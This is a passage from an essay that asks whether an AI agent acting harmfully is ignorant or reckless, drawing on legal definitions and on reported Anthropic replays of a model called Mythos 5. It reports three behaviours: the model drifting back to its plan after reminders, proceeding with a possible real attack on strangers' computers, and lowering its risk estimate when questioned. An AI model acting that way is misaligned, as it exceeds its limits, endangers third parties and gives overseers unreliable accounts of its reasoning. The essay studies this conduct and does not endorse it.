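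Perhaps a benevolent agent can't be reckless. At a 20% risk, deleting the folder has an expected value of −4 for the user, so an agent that maximises the user's utility won't do it. If an agent writes "20%" and deletes the folder anyway, either it isn't maximising the user's utility or it is acting on a different figure.

But a benevolent agent can know the risk and misjudge how much the loss would matter. If it thinks that losing the work would cost the user 20 and not 60, it calculates

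0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4

and goes ahead. It has consciously taken a risk that a reasonable person would call unjustified, so it could be reckless in the law's sense while doing its best for the user. Its ignorance is about what the user values.

Real models also don't maximise anything consistently. Mythos 5 usually obeyed just after a reminder but often drifted back to its plan a few steps later. An agent like that may have a good aim that doesn't reliably control what it does. It doesn't meet the strict definition of a benevolent but ignorant AI, because it isn't choosing the act it estimates to be best. Calling it malign would also be misleading.

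The hardest case is an agent that persuades itself to discount what it knows. In one of Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When a researcher asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less and continued. At 5%, continuing is worth the risk only if the possible harm is less than 19 times the gain, and at 1.5% the limit is about 66 times. The gain was progress in a practice exercise and the possible harm was an attack on strangers' computers, so neither estimate comes close to justifying the risk.

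To cover people who avoid facing the facts, the Code counts someone as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe it isn't. For Mythos 5, much would depend on whether it really believed in the simulation. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, but doubts that the stated belief was entirely genuine. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

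The remedy also depends on whether the agent was ignorant or reckless, since supplying missing facts would help with ignorance but wouldn't teach a reckless agent to stop. Some of Anthropic's training tasks are impossible by design and reward a model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. It trained another version with a wider range of tasks meant to teach appropriate limits. In simulated tests that scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, that version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.
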